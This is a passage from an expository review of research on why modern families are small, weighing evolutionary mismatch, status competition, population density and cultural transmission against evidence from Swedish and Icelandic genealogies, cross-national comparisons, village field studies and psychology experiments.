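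The advantages lasted to the grandchildren of the sample members, whose school marks were 0.21 standard deviations higher if the original family had one or two children rather than seven or more. But family size accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in university entry among the grandchildren, down from 2.0% among the sample members.

None of this led to more descendants. The table compares sample members from families of seven or more with those from families of one or two. A positive number means people from the large families had more descendants.

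| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Children | +0.05 | −0.02 to 0.11 |
| Grandchildren | +0.11 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Great-grandchildren born by 2009 | +0.24 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Estimated long-term fitness | +0.12 | 0.05 to 0.18 |

For a couple with two children to have as many grandchildren as a couple with seven, each of the two would need to have 3.5 times as many children as each of the seven. In Sweden, children from small and large families had about the same number of children each, even though more children died young in the large families.

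The last row of the table combines descendants of different generations. For each living descendant, Goodman and colleagues estimated the number of children still to come, assuming that Swedish birth and death rates stayed as they were in 2009. A childless woman of 39, for instance, had a 7.2% chance of giving birth in the next year. They then weighted this number by the share of genes that the descendant had inherited from the sample member:

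estimated fitness = sum over all living descendants of (expected future children × relatedness).

Relatedness is 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and 1/8 for a great-grandchild. A person with two grandchildren who can each expect 1.5 more children, and one great-grandchild who can expect 1.8, would score 2 × 1.5 × 1/4 + 1.8 × 1/8, or 0.975.

Goodman and her colleagues also found that sample members who had more children themselves had more later descendants. The relationship was close to a straight line over the whole range, for people from both higher and lower social positions, with no decline beyond a moderate number of children. The number of children correlated at 0.84 with estimated fitness. Some correlation is inevitable, since people without children have no later descendants, but the number of descendants could still have leveled off or fallen among large families. The number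 of children that would have maximized fitness was therefore far above the average of 1.7.

The number of great-grandchildren was a less reliable guide. People whose parents did unskilled work had fewer grandchildren than people from the highest social group, but more great-grandchildren by 2009. This was because each generation had children earlier, so more of the fourth had already been born, and not because families had become larger. An earlier start brings no lasting advantage when families are too small to replace themselves, so counting a generation before it is complete can be misleading.

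This study is the strongest evidence against theories that small families maximize fitness today. It fits Kaplan's view that parents limit births to equip their children for competition, following a rule that no longer leaves them with more descendants. It also meets one condition for a mismatch, that the behaviour reduces fitness now, at least in this population. It cannot establish that the rule evolved or that it promoted fitness in the past.

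### A real cost, but a small one

A 1995 study of New Mexican men by Kaplan, Lancaster and two colleagues had also found that having a small family brought no gain in grandchildren. The Swedish researchers considered its sample weak because it was opportunistic and contained only men. The study also followed families only as far as the men's grandchildren. The Uppsala study included women, covered two more generations and found a similar result, which makes it much less likely that the New Mexican finding came from the way the men were recruited.

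In Iceland, by contrast, people with more siblings did have fewer children. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* (Lynch, 2016) used a national genealogy to study 167,280 people born between 1700 and 1919, before the country's demographic transition. Each additional sibling was associated with 0.07 fewer children and a lifespan about nine months shorter. Lynch concludes that parents faced a trade-off between having children and investing in them.

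That does not mean small families were best for fitness. The table gives Lynch's approximate averages for selected family sizes. The last column multiplies the number of children in a family by the average number of children each of them had.

| Children in the family | Average lifespan of each (years) | Average children of each | Grandchildren of the couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 2.71 | 2.7 |
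| 2 | 52.2 | 2.55 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 52.0 | 2.50 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 2.38 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 48.2 | 2.33 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 45.6 | 2.11 | 21.1 |

If the loss were exactly 0.07 per sibling at every size, a couple with *n* children would have *n* × (2.78 − 0.07*n*) grandchildren. That number is greatest when *n* is about 20, more children than almost any woman could have. The trade-off would be real but far too weak to make a small family the best choice.

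The true harm to children from having more siblings could be smaller than the table indicates if many parents had another child to replace one who died. Lynch doubts that this explains the whole pattern, but does not rule it out. The harm could also be larger, because there were no data on wealth, and richer couples may have had more children and supported them better.

In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) studied three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, using husbands' occupations to allow for such differences. They too found evidence of a trade-off, but according to Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder it was not strong enough for the women with the most births to have fewer surviving children than other women.

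*The long-lasting legacy of reproduction* used genealogies to estimate people's genetic contribution to later populations after at least eight generations, and ten on average. It found that the number of children a person had still affected that contribution. This makes it harder to argue that records always end too soon to show the benefits of a small family. However, people ten generations ago were not choosing between one child and two in a society with pensions and universities, so the result applies only indirectly to modern families.

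### Which men and women have more children

Evolutionary writers have often argued that people are maladapted to modern conditions because the rich no longer have more children than the poor. On this view, people still compete for status, but status no longer brings them more descendants. More recent data suggest that richer men do have more children than poorer men in several countries. Researchers used to miss this partly because they combined men with women or left out the childless.

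In *Childlessness drives the sex difference*, Barthold, Myrskylä and Jones (2012) compared income with lifetime number of children in 13 European countries. Women with higher incomes had fewer children, while among men the relationship was flat or slightly positive. This difference between the sexes was largely due to differences in childlessness.

Hopcroft (2022) examined the incomes of both spouses in US marriages, using a 2014 government survey that recorded the biological children of men as well as women. Husbands with higher incomes had more children, while wives with higher incomes had fewer. The spouse's income also mattered, so the men with the most children had high incomes and wives who earned little. The pattern also held among people aged 45 to 65, most of whom had finished having children.

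Childlessness cannot explain all of this, since the pattern remained when Hopcroft looked only at people with children. In *The More Things Change*, a summary for the Institute for Family Studies, she describes the differences as "not large" and warns that income may partly result from having children. Mothers often cut their working hours, while fathers may work more or receive better pay. If so, a wife's low income may not have led her to have more children.

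In *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men*, Kolk and Barclay avoid this problem for men by using a measure taken before almost any of them were fathers. They linked Swedish birth registers to the intelligence tests that men took at 17 to 20 for compulsory military service. Theسample covered 779,146 men born between 1951 and 1967, who were followed to at least age 45. Test scores correlate with later earnings and occupation, though they are not a measure of income. Men with the lowest scores had the fewest children, mainly because more of them remained childless.

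Kolk and Barclay also compared brothers, which removes the influence of everything they shared while growing up. The relationship between score and number of children became stronger. Compared with a brother who had an average score, men in the lowest group had 0.58 fewer children and men in the highest had 0.14 more. The larger gap at the bottom suggests that the relationship exists more because serious disadvantage keeps men from becoming fathers than because exceptional ability helps them have large families. Poor health and difficulty finding or keeping a partner may be part of the reason.

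The Uppsala records show a similar pattern from a generation earlier. Sons of parents in higher social positions had more children, largely because sons of poorer parents were more likely to remain childless. But the parents' social position had no effect on how many children their grandchildren had, although it was still associated with better education and higher income.

The pattern for women depends on whether researchers measure income or net worth, which is what people own minus what they owe. In *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* (2016), Stulp, Sear and colleagues studied Americans born between 1957 and 1964. Women's income tended to lower their fertility, while net worth more often went with higher fertility. This suggests that the time and commitment needed to earn a high income, rather than wealth itself, reduce births. A woman who inherits a house, for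 example, has more resources for children without having to spend her twenties and thirties earning the money to buy one.

The negative relationship for women may also be disappearing. Hopcroft mentions some evidence of change in recent Scandinavian generations. The Institute for Family Studies' *More Money, More Babies, Part 3* describes a study of tens of millions of Dutch administrative records from 2008 to 2022, in which both men and women with higher personal incomes had higher birth rates, and the effect grew over the period. The institute uses the study to argue that policies to raise birth rates are worth trying, so its summary is not neutral. Yearly birth rates can also reflect timing. If women increasingly wait until they earn well before having a child, high earners will have more births in a given year even if their families end up no larger.

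Surveys can undercount men's children. In the American survey that Stulp and his colleagues used, women reported 8% more births than men. Older men outside the sample may have fathered some of the extra children, but the researchers think it more likely that men failed to report children, especially from earlier relationships, or dropped out of the survey. If poorer men leave out more of their children than richer men do, richer men's advantage in number of children will look larger than it is. The Swedish registers largely avoid this problem because they identify the father in more than 99% of births.

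### Why this does not make small families optimal

These findings weaken the claim that status no longer leads to children. Higher-status men have more children, as evolutionary theory would predict from the past. The claim is better supported for women, though the net worth results suggest that women have fewer children because they pursue careers, not because of the wealth those careers bring.

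But a difference between rich and poor men does not explain why both have so few children. Suppose every father has two children, and 90% of richer men become fathers but only 70% of poorer men do. Richer men then average 1.8 children and poorer men 1.4. In this example, higher income makes men more likely to become fathers but does not affect their decision to stop at two. If these fathers could have raised four children without reducing each child's prospects, rich and poor fathers alike would be well short of their maximum fitness.

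Actual family sizes vary more, but many cluster around two children. Stulp and colleagues compared the American figures with a statistical model in which everyone has children at the same average rate and differences arise by chance. If the average is two, such a model predicts that about 14% of people have no children, 27% have one and 27% have two. Among white Americans, about twice as many people had two children as the model predicted, and fewer than predicted had none or only one. The researchers think this reflects a norm of having two children. Under such a norm, income can have little effect on family size, except by determining who has a family at all.

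A man's income may help him find a partner only by being higher than other men's, so the difference in fertility between rich and poor men does not imply that births will rise when everyone becomes richer. The absolute cost of children also matters, so economic growth could still help some couples have children, but comparing richer and poorer men in the same year cannot show by how much.

Stulp and Barrett (2015), in *Wealth, fertility and adaptive behaviour in industrial populations*, reached a similar position after reviewing studies that followed people over time. Most of these studies found that wealth increased fertility, but fertility still seemed to be below the level that would maximize fitness. They therefore warn against simple claims that modern human behaviour is maladaptive. They stress that individual and social influences interact, and that economic insecurity is important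 in decisions about children.

In *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* (2016), Stulp, Sear and Barrett accept that the Swedish results suggest low fertility reduces fitness in the long term. But they criticize researchers who infer a mismatch just from the differences between ancestral and modern life, without measuring fitness.

Judging a whole population's behaviour as adaptive or maladaptive can also mislead, because one population can contain both kinds. An unemployed young man who looks for work before he looks for a wife may be improving his chances of having descendants. He may later lose fitness by stopping at two children when he could support four.

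### What the records cannot rule out

Unmeasured differences between families are the most serious difficulty. Parents who have four children may be healthier, more religious or better supported by relatives than parents who have two, and these advantages could hide a trade-off.

To conceal a trade-off strong enough to cancel the gain from a third child, the hidden advantages would have to raise the average number of grandchildren per child by 50%. For families of four children compared with two, they would have to double it. Differences in health or religion might hide a modest trade-off in Sweden, but it is hard to see how they could hide one strong enough to make two children better than four.

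Lynch's Icelandic data give direct evidence that families differ in ways the records do not capture. Full siblings resembled one another in how many children they had (a correlation of 0.19), but parents and children did not resemble each other at all. Siblings grow up in the same household, so something about the household probably mattered. Without information on income or occupation, Lynch could not find out what it was.

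The Swedish records also cover only one index generation in one part of a country with a generous welfare state and little inequality. Goodman and colleagues expect family size to affect children's social success more where the state does less. It might then also have more effect on whether those children marry and have children. In South Korea, where secure work strongly affects whether a man has a family, one more child to educate could harm its siblings' prospects more than it did in Uppsala. Nobody seems to have tested this with records that reach the grandchildren.

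The time covered is also short. The great-grandchildren of the Uppsala sample were still being born in 2009, and the researchers estimated future births from the national average for people of the same age, sex and number of children. This method gave well-educated and poorly educated descendants the same prospects if they matched on those three measures, so it could not include any reproductive advantage that status brought only after 2009.

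Sweden had no famine or war on its own soil between 1915 and 2009, so the records can't be used to test the theory that high status benefits a lineage by protecting it in rare disasters. But someone with four children had about twice as many later descendants as someone with two. For high status to make up for this one difference, the smaller family's descendants would have to be about twice as likely to survive the disaster.

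Smallpox killed about 26% of Iceland's population between 1707 and 1709, and about a quarter died after the Laki volcano erupted in 1783. These disasters would be good tests of the theory if researchers knew which families had been rich beforehand. *The impact of parental investment on lifetime reproductive success in Iceland* suggests that some of the reproductive gain after a disaster may have gone to poorer survivors rather than to families that had been rich before it. Icelanders often needed a farm before they could marry, and the deaths left farms vacant, which may have let poorer survivors marry.

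Finally, researchers' choices can affect the results. Stulp and his colleagues point out that Hopcroft had used the same American survey in an earlier study but selected different people from it. For example, she included several members of the same household and people who had been in prison, and they did not. They also cite two studies in which such choices led to opposite conclusions. These choices can affect small differences between income groups much more easily than the straight-line relationship in Sweden between number of children and number of later descendants, because changing the sample slightly would be unlikely to turn that line into a curve that peaked at two children.

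### Whose success do small families serve?

The Swedish study found that small families improve the social position of descendants, but this finding does not establish that parents limit births for this reason. A couple who stop at one child may also have more money for themselves, an easier path to promotion and more freedom to move for work. Those benefits could be their reason for stopping, with their child's better schooling a side effect.

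Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder think researchers have neglected this possibility because they have concentrated so much on the trade-off between the number and quality of children. In their view, the main trade-off in modern societies may be between having children and the parents' own social and economic success. They suggest researchers should pay less attention to how many children people choose to have and more to whether they have a child now or later. Someone who decides every year that next year would be better may end up with none, without ever deciding against children.

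The proposal accounts for childlessness. It also fits the finding that women who earn more tend to have fewer children, since motherhood usually interrupts a woman's career more than fatherhood interrupts a man's. It avoids the weak point in Kaplan's theory because it doesn't require people to have evolved a rule for limiting births to benefit the children they already have.

Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder cite an analysis that followed women year by year and found that, in at least some settings, having children limited women's education more than education limited their childbearing. Graduates could therefore have fewer children partly because women who had children early never graduated. Children and status would still conflict, but this would not show that ambitious women had fewer children in order to get ahead.

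It is hard to tell from records of completed families whether parents were protecting their own position or their children's prospects, because a small family helps with both. The timing of births would be more informative. If people are protecting their own position, they should delay even the first child when a birth would threaten their job or training, and have it sooner when their position is secure. If they are protecting their children's prospects, the cost of schooling should most affect whether people who are already parents have another child.

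## Comparisons between countries and field studies of communities

Family records let researchers count descendants but give little evidence about which features of modern life made families small, so researchers look for those features by comparing places. Psychologists and demographers have compared countries to see whether people have fewer children where the population is denser. Anthropologists have studied small groups of villages, where they can measure several possible causes in the same women.

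### Population density and births

Many animals breed less when they are crowded, and experiments on species such as great tits and killifish suggest that crowding itself is the cause. *Population density is a key factor in declining human fertility* (Lutz, Testa and Penn, 2006) looked for the same pattern in people, using records from 145 countries. It used fixed effects models, which compare each country with itself in other years and so remove lasting differences such as climate. After the researchers adjusted for the main social and economic variables, fertility was lower when density was higher. The number of children people wanted also declined with density.

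*When it's too crowded to have kids* (2011), a Per Square Mile blog post on this research, mentions as exceptions that the Irish wanted larger families than average and the Germans smaller ones. Such differences may be passed down from earlier generations. Testa and Grilli's *L'influence des différences de fécondité dans les régions européennes* studied people aged 20 to 39 in the regions of 15 European countries and found that their ideal family size was influenced by how many children the older generations around them had had. People in a thinly populated region might therefore want more children because large families used to be normal there, regardless of how they feel about space.

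In *The crowded life is a slow life*, Sng, Neuberg and colleagues (2017) used life history theory, an evolutionary framework, to propose that people respond to crowding by building up their abilities before having children and by investing more in each child. They compared countries, then US states, and found that people in denser places planned further ahead, married later, had fewer children and invested more in education. Jarrett (2017), in *High population density seems to shift us into a future-oriented mindset*, reports that the pattern across countries remained after adjustment for urbanisation, economic development and population size.

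These studies each looked at a single point in time, so they could not show whether fertility falls as a country becomes more densely populated. *Increasing population densities predict decreasing fertility rates over time* (Rotella, Varnum and colleagues, 2021) used yearly figures for 174 countries from 1950 to 2019. Its main model separated a country's average density from its yearly departures from that average. Fertility fell faster in countries that were denser on average, and faster still where density had risen above the country's own average. The effect of average density was modest. If the researchers used natural logarithms of density, fertility in a country twice as dense as another would have fallen by about half a child more per woman over the whole period (0.01 × 0.69 × 69 years = 0.48).

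The model accounted for 31% of the variation in fertility, which Rotella and her colleagues attribute to density. But the model also included the calendar year, and fertility fell almost everywhere between 1950 and 2019, so density's own contribution could be much smaller.

Two things that both change steadily over time will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The researchers therefore removed the time trends from fertility and density and checked whether the remaining ups and downs still moved in opposite directions. They did in 116 of the 174 countries, and the link was statistically significant in 98 of those. In 37 other countries, fertility was significantly higher when density was higher, while chance alone would have produced about nine such results. More than a quarter of the 135 countries with a significant result therefore contradicted the hypothesis.

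Rotella and colleagues had predicted that crowding would give people little reason to delay having children where life is short and uncertain, or where people compete by violence rather than by skill. The link between crowding and lower fertility was indeed weaker in countries with more homicide and more infectious disease. It was essentially absent in countries that were poor, very unequal or very religious.

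### What country comparisons cannot separate

Much of this has a simpler explanation. Watling points out in *Does higher density cause lower birth rates?* that few countries' borders moved during the period, so a change in density is just a change in population, which depends mainly on past births and deaths. Suppose that fertility in one country falls from six children per woman to two, while its population quadruples because most children now survive. In another country, fertility falls from 2.4 to 1.6 and the population grows by a fifth. The first country has the larger rise in density and the larger fall in fertility, even if crowding has never affected any couple in either place.

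The demographic transition produces this pattern wherever it happens, because deaths fall first, the population grows, and births fall later. Watling argues that removing a straight-line trend doesn't solve the problem, because births usually stay high for a long time, drop quickly and then level off. The transition could also explain the exceptions without a theory about harsh environments. In a poor country at an early stage of the transition, the population is growing but fertility has barely begun to fall, so the link between the two will be weak.

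National density is also a poor measure of how crowded people are. Egypt has 113 people per square kilometre, less than half the British figure, but most of the country is empty desert and nearly all Egyptians live in places with over 1,000. The Netherlands is nearly four times as dense as Egypt on paper, though most Dutch people have more space around them than most Egyptians do. Watling recommends population-weighted density, which averages the density of each district according to how many people live there:

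weighted density = sum over districts of (district's share of the population × district's density).

A country with 10 million people and 100,000 square kilometres has an ordinary density of 100 people per square kilometre. If 9 million of those people live on 5,000 square kilometres, its weighted density is about 1,620 people per square kilometre, which is much closer to what the typical inhabitant experiences.

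Watling also accuses the researchers of putting a long list of controls into one regression without justifying them. This criticism seems mistaken, because they added the controls one at a time. However, adding them separately has a drawback, because density may be correlated with wealth, schooling and white-collar work all at once. If the researchers adjust for only one of these, the others could still produce the correlation. Most of the controls also came from a single year, such as 2019 for contraceptive use and 2013 for human development, so they cannot account for changes in a country's fertility since 1950. The researchers did not control for housing costs, although expensive homes are one of the most obvious ways in which crowding could discourage births without any evolved response to crowds.

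Individual countries fit the theory badly. Colombia has fewer than 50 people per square kilometre and had a fertility rate of 1.01 in 2025. Nigeria is several times as dense and has far higher fertility. Most Colombians live in cities, but using that to defend the theory would require evidence about cities rather than countries. The timing is often wrong as well. The American baby boom took place while the population was growing. South Korea's population grew by about 30% between 1983 and 2023, while its fertility rate fell by two thirds. Density might have had a small effect in both cases, but something else caused most of the change.

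Comparisons also treat countries as independent cases, though many have a shared history. Sweden and Norway have much of their religious, legal and economic history in common, so finding the same pattern in both is weaker evidence than finding it in two unconnected societies. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Because many countries are related in this way, a sample of 174 may contain only a few dozen independent histories. Rotella and her colleagues repeated their main analysis within world regions, which helps account for differences between regions such as Europe and Africa, but not for the shared history of neighbours within a region.

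### A comparison within 23 countries

A study of individuals avoids some of these difficulties. *Income and Sex Moderate the Association Between Population Density and Reproduction* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2024) used records from a company that runs dating sites for single people looking for a long-term partner. After exclusions, the sample contained 4,432,440 members, aged 43.5 on average, in 317 states or provinces of 23 countries. Members reported how many children they had and rated their own income from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, national inequality, and the wealth of the state and the country.

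They expected crowding to matter most to people with little money, who would feel the greatest need to compete before starting a family. They also expected it to matter more to men than to women, because men's chances of finding a partner depend more on their resources. The table gives the change in number of children for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of density. Low and high income mean one standard deviation below and above the state average.

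| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −0.027 | −0.017 | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Women | −0.007 (not significant) | −0.001 (not significant) | +0.005 (not significant) |

The pattern matches the prediction, but the effects are tiny. The coefficient for the whole sample was −0.010. Assuming natural logarithms again, people in a state ten times as dense as another would have 0.023 fewer children each, or about one child fewer for every 43 people. Even among low-income men, the difference would be one child for every 16 men. Yong and colleagues respond that small effects can add up across large populations and long periods. That is reasonable for a trait under selection over many generations, but a difference of 0.02 children cannot explain why families shrank from five children to two.

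The results for women are a more serious problem. Every child has a mother, so if crowding reduces births, women in dense states should have fewer children. In this sample they did not, at any level of income. The link among men could mean that in dense places more poor men remain childless while other men have more children. Men may also have underreported their children. Women on the sites reported about 0.27 more children than comparable men, perhaps because mothers more often have custody after a separation and fathers can more easily leave children out of a dating profile. This gap is over four times the estimated effect of a tenfold difference in density on low-income men, so a small difference in candour between men in the city and men in the country could produce the result.

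The dating-site sample also leaves out people in lasting relationships, who have many of the children. If childless men in cities are more likely to join than childless men in villages, dense states will appear to have fewer children per man. Young adults without children also move to cities for work, and many parents leave for more space, so the number of children people have can affect where they live, as well as the reverse.

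The finding about income also has a simple economic explanation. Housing usually costs more in dense places, and high rents are hardest on people with low incomes. The researchers did not control for housing costs or measure whether members felt they were competing. They did address Galton's problem by averaging each country's characteristics with those of neighbours whose capitals were within 2,000 kilometres, and the links with density remained. But they measured density by state, and this adjustment does not account for similarities between adjacent states.

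None of the 23 countries was in Asia. The data were meant to test the theory of status competition, which was developed largely to explain fertility in East Asia, where it is lowest, so the theory's most important case remains untested.

### Experiments with crowding

An experiment can remove the differences between people who live in crowded places and people who don't. In one of Sng's studies, some participants read an article about crowding and others read nothing. They then chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later, such as $100 tomorrow or $150 in 90 days. Those who had read the article were more willing to wait. In another study, participants listened to crowd noise or white noise. Crowd noise had a similar but only marginal effect, according to Reason's *High Population Density Just Might Be Good for You*.

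In two further studies, on relationships and children, participants read an article about either growing human crowds in the United States or growing numbers of squirrels. The squirrel article also describes a rising population, so it is a better control than no article. After reading about human crowds, students preferred fewer and more committed relationships but wanted as many children as before. Jarrett reports that only an older group, recruited online and with an average age of 30, preferred to have fewer children and invest more in each.

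The researchers interpret this as a response that depends on life stage, since students are looking for partners and people of 30 are thinking about families. But the two groups differed in more than age, and a simple version of the hypothesis would have predicted an effect on both. A supporter could also have explained the opposite result, an effect only on the students' wishes, by arguing that only the young can still adjust their plans.

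The experiments show that thinking about crowds can change what people say they want immediately afterwards. They don't show that the change lasts, or that it leads to fewer births. Someone who lives in a city for ten years may get used to the crowds, in which case a brief exposure would exaggerate the effect. Or the crowds may influence her so gradually that a short article would understate it. The article may also have changed people's answers through ordinary reasoning. A reader who learns that the country is filling up might expect schools and houses to cost more, and want fewer children for that reason.

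### Is slowing down still adaptive?

If density does reduce births, the response may still serve people's fitness, as Sng and his co-authors argue in Scientific American's *Does Living in Crowded Places Drive People Crazy?*. In a crowded place, a few well-prepared children may do better than many poorly prepared ones, so having fewer may be adaptive. Alternatively, the response may have evolved among people who rarely met strangers and may no longer be adaptive. In an ancestral band, more competitors meant less food for each person. In a modern city, they may mean more jobs and better hospitals, but people might still react to the crowd as a sign of scarcity.

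Yong and colleagues combine the two views. They argue that competing for status is still adaptive for people who succeed, but that modern cities have intensified the competition so much that others never start a family.

The winners' success does not show that competing is adaptive, however, because nobody knows beforehand whether they will win. For example, 100 men might put off having a family to compete for good jobs. If the 60 who succeed average 1.8 children and the 40 who fail average 0.5, the whole group averages 1.28. If similar men who never competed average 1.4, competing reduced fitness on average, even though the winners had the most children.

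None of these density studies can show which account is right, because both accounts predict fewer births in dense places and a stronger effect on people with little money, and the researchers counted children at most. To choose between the accounts, researchers would have to count the grandchildren of people who delayed having children and of people in the same crowded place who did not. The Swedish records described earlier are a reason to doubt that small families bring a reproductive advantage, but Goodman and her colleagues did not compare crowded districts with sparse ones.

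A test of the response itself would be easier. If the response is adaptive, it should depend on real competition, so people in a dense city with plentiful jobs and cheap housing should not have fewer children, whereas if it is misfiring, crowds alone could trigger it. Studies that measured perceived crowding, actual scarcity and births separately could distinguish the two possibilities. Rotella and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about the mechanism. The current evidence gives slight support to the causal chains through crowds of strangers and through delayed adulthood, but none to the claim that either involves a mismatch.

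### Risk, money or culture in Bangladesh

Fieldworkers can study why births fell in a single population whose members share a government, a climate and most of their history. *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models of fertility decline* (Shenk, Towner and colleagues, 2013) groups the proposed causes of a rapid fall in fertility in rural Bangladesh into three sets: risks, such as the chance that children will die; the economic costs and benefits of investing in oneself and one's children; and the spread of small-family norms from person to person.

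The usual way to test a theory is to check whether one of its variables has a statistically significant effect. That is not much use here, since variables from all three sets may pass. Shenk and her colleagues instead compared whole models by how well each accounted for the same women's family sizes. Methods of this kind reward a good fit but penalize extra variables, which always improve the fit a little. A common measure is Akaike's information criterion,

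AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate and *L* is the probability it gives to the observed data. Lower values are better. A model with three more variables therefore has to raise ln *L* by more than 3 to be preferred.

The economic models did best, whether the researchers counted all births or only surviving children. The result for surviving children matters because, if parents had only stopped replacing children who died, births would have fallen but the number of survivors would have stayed about the same. Combining models also improved their performance, which suggests that several causes worked together. Rotella and colleagues cite the study as evidence that falling mortality is not enough to explain the decline and that work outside farming is linked to smaller families.

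This evidence favours delayed adulthood over the other three causal chains, and it also fits Kaplan's theory of embodied capital. It supports the idea that people respond to costs and benefits, but it cannot show that investing more in each child brings more descendants.

The models were not compared on entirely equal terms, because some of their variables are easier to measure than others. A woman can report fairly accurately how long she went to school or how much land her family owns, but it is much harder to measure whom she admires or where she got her ideas about family size. A model with well-measured variables can fit the data better than one whose variables are closer to the true cause. Schooling also belongs to all three sets of variables. It gives a woman better-paid work, exposes her to teachers and classmates with small families, and may help her keep her children alive. Putting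 it in the economic model attributes all of these effects to economics. Colleran notes that demographers have argued for decades that economic and cultural causes are too entangled to separate completely.

### Educated neighbours in Poland

If small families spread by imitation, a woman's family size should depend on the people around her as well as on her own circumstances. Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, using 22 rural communities in Poland where fertility was still high. In simplified form, their question was whether *c* differs from zero in

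number of children = *a* + *b* × (woman's own education) + *c* × (average education in her community).

Women with the same amount of schooling had fewer children in communities where average education was higher, and the community's education had a larger effect than the woman's own. Family sizes also varied less in the better-educated communities, mainly because the less educated women there had fewer children than expected from their own schooling. Those women also had more educated people in their social networks. The communities' level of economic modernization did not explain the pattern.

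This is the best field evidence for the chain through prestige, since less educated women seem to have adopted the family size of their more educated neighbours. The result resembles the spread of small families in Borenstein's model of linked groups. It also suggests that studies of individuals can miss much of education's effect because they count only *b* as its effect.

Even so, imitation is not the only possible explanation. Kaplan's theory also predicts a negative *c*, since a child who grows up among the children of graduates needs more schooling to compete with them for jobs. Places with educated residents may differ in ways that surveys do not fully record, such as the quality of the local school or the distance to a city, and women who want small families may prefer to live there. Errors in measuring a woman's own education would also exaggerate *c*, because her neighbours' education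 would then partly serve as a measure of hers.

Evidence about whom women admire would help to show whether they have small families because they copy people with prestige or because they weigh the cost and value of schooling. If they copy, a poorly educated woman should follow respected neighbours who have two children, even when the neighbours' reasons do not apply to her, for instance because she could not pay for a child to go to university. If she is weighing schooling instead, neighbours whose situation differs from hers should not influence her.

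### Friends and contraception in Ethiopia

In *Social transmission and the spread of modern contraception in rural Ethiopia*, Alvergne, Gibson and colleagues (2011) studied over 900 women in four villages where fewer than a fifth used modern contraception. They tested whether the timing of a woman's first use depended on how many of her friends and her husband's friends had used it, and on how close she lived to other users.

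Contact with contraceptive users made little difference to whether women adopted contraception. A religious norm and the women's own characteristics, such as their education and the number of children they already had, were better predictors. This counts against the idea that contraception spreads mainly because women copy their friends, at least in the early stages.

The researchers found little social influence even though their comparison should overstate it, which makes the result more informative than a strong effect would have been. Friends tend to resemble each other in schooling, wealth and religion, so women who use contraception will often have friends who use it even if nobody influences anybody. But so few women in the villages used contraception that many had hardly anyone to copy. Influence could also have come from health workers, schools or the radio, which reach people who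 have no friends in common.

The study gives little support to the simplest version of the contraceptive explanation, that the arrival of a new method is enough to lower births. Most women in the villages had not adopted modern methods, and those who had differed from the others in ways that probably affected whether they wanted another child.

The Polish and Ethiopian results need not conflict. Under Colleran's distinction between the origin and the spread of low fertility, individual circumstances could matter most for the first women who limit births, and neighbours could matter more once small families are common enough to imitate. But the two studies also measured different things. A woman can use contraception to space her births and still have a large family, and she can copy a neighbour's family size without copying her contraceptive method. To test whether the causes change as fertility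 falls, researchers would have to follow the same villages from before the decline began, recording each woman's friends, costs and wishes before she decided whether to have another child.

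## Experiments on births and the wish for children

Researchers in the Polish and Ethiopian villages could record who a woman's neighbours were but could not choose them. Experimenters can randomly assign people to read about danger, or villages to get free contraceptives, so the groups they compare should be similar at the start. In most such experiments, researchers only ask people about the children they want. A few interventions, and the uneven spread of television, have let researchers count births.

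### Violence in the news and the timing of a first child

According to the simplest version of life history theory, danger should make people have children sooner, because those who wait may die before having any. Griskevicius, Delton and colleagues first looked for this pattern in 373 American counties (*Environmental Contingency in Life History Strategies*, 2011). Parents were younger where violent crime was more common, even after adjustment for income, but property crime was not linked to their age. The link with violence was much weaker than the link with income (standardized coefficients of −0.15 and 0.75).

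They then ran experiments. In the first, 170 students read one of two articles laid out like a New York Times page. One described a rise in random shootings and the other a person searching the house for lost keys. The students, who were 19 on average and had no children, thought the article was for a memory test. While they waited for the test, they answered questions about whether they wanted a child in the next few years.

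Reading about violence had no overall effect on the students' answers. But those who had felt poor as children became somewhat keener on having a child soon, and those who had felt wealthy became somewhat less keen. Neither shift was statistically significant on its own, though the difference between them was (p = 0.019).

In a second experiment, 182 students estimated how many years they would wait before having a child. After reading about violence, students from poorer homes wanted a child sooner and those from richer homes wanted one later, and this time both shifts were significant. In a third experiment, with 106 students, those from richer families leaned more towards putting education and career ahead of starting a family. In the first two experiments, each shift accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in answers. The students' current finances made no difference to their response.

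The repeated pattern is less likely to be a fluke, but it does not match the simple prediction. If danger leads some people to start having children sooner and others later, the average may not change. The result also does not easily explain low fertility. It implies that as a country becomes safer, people from poorer homes should wait longer and people from richer homes should start sooner, yet both groups now start late. The experimenters also could not randomly assign students to rich or poor childhoods, so the difference between the two groups could come from something else about their families, such as religion.

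### Thoughts of death and the number of children wanted

In *Life after death* (2008), Mathews and Sear reported an online experiment at the London School of Economics with 872 students. Half of them answered questions about death before saying how many children they would ideally have. According to Times Higher Education, men who answered these questions wanted an average of 2.52 children, compared with 2.29 for men who did not. Women's answers did not differ significantly, and the questions did not change either sex's views on the costs and benefits of children.

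Mathews (2010), in *From Grave to Cradle*, reported a larger experiment with nearly 3,000 students at universities in southern Britain. It had separate questionnaires on adult deaths and child deaths, and a third on dental health to test whether any unpleasant subject would have the same effect. The adjusted differences in the table account for background characteristics such as religion and number of siblings.

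| Questions asked first | Men's average ideal | Women's average ideal | Adjusted difference, men | Adjusted difference, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.30 | – | – |
| Adult deaths | 2.56 | 2.34 | +0.28 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Child deaths | 2.15 | 2.53 | −0.37 | −0.22 |
| Dental health | – | – | −0.15 (not significant) | −0.12 (not significant) |

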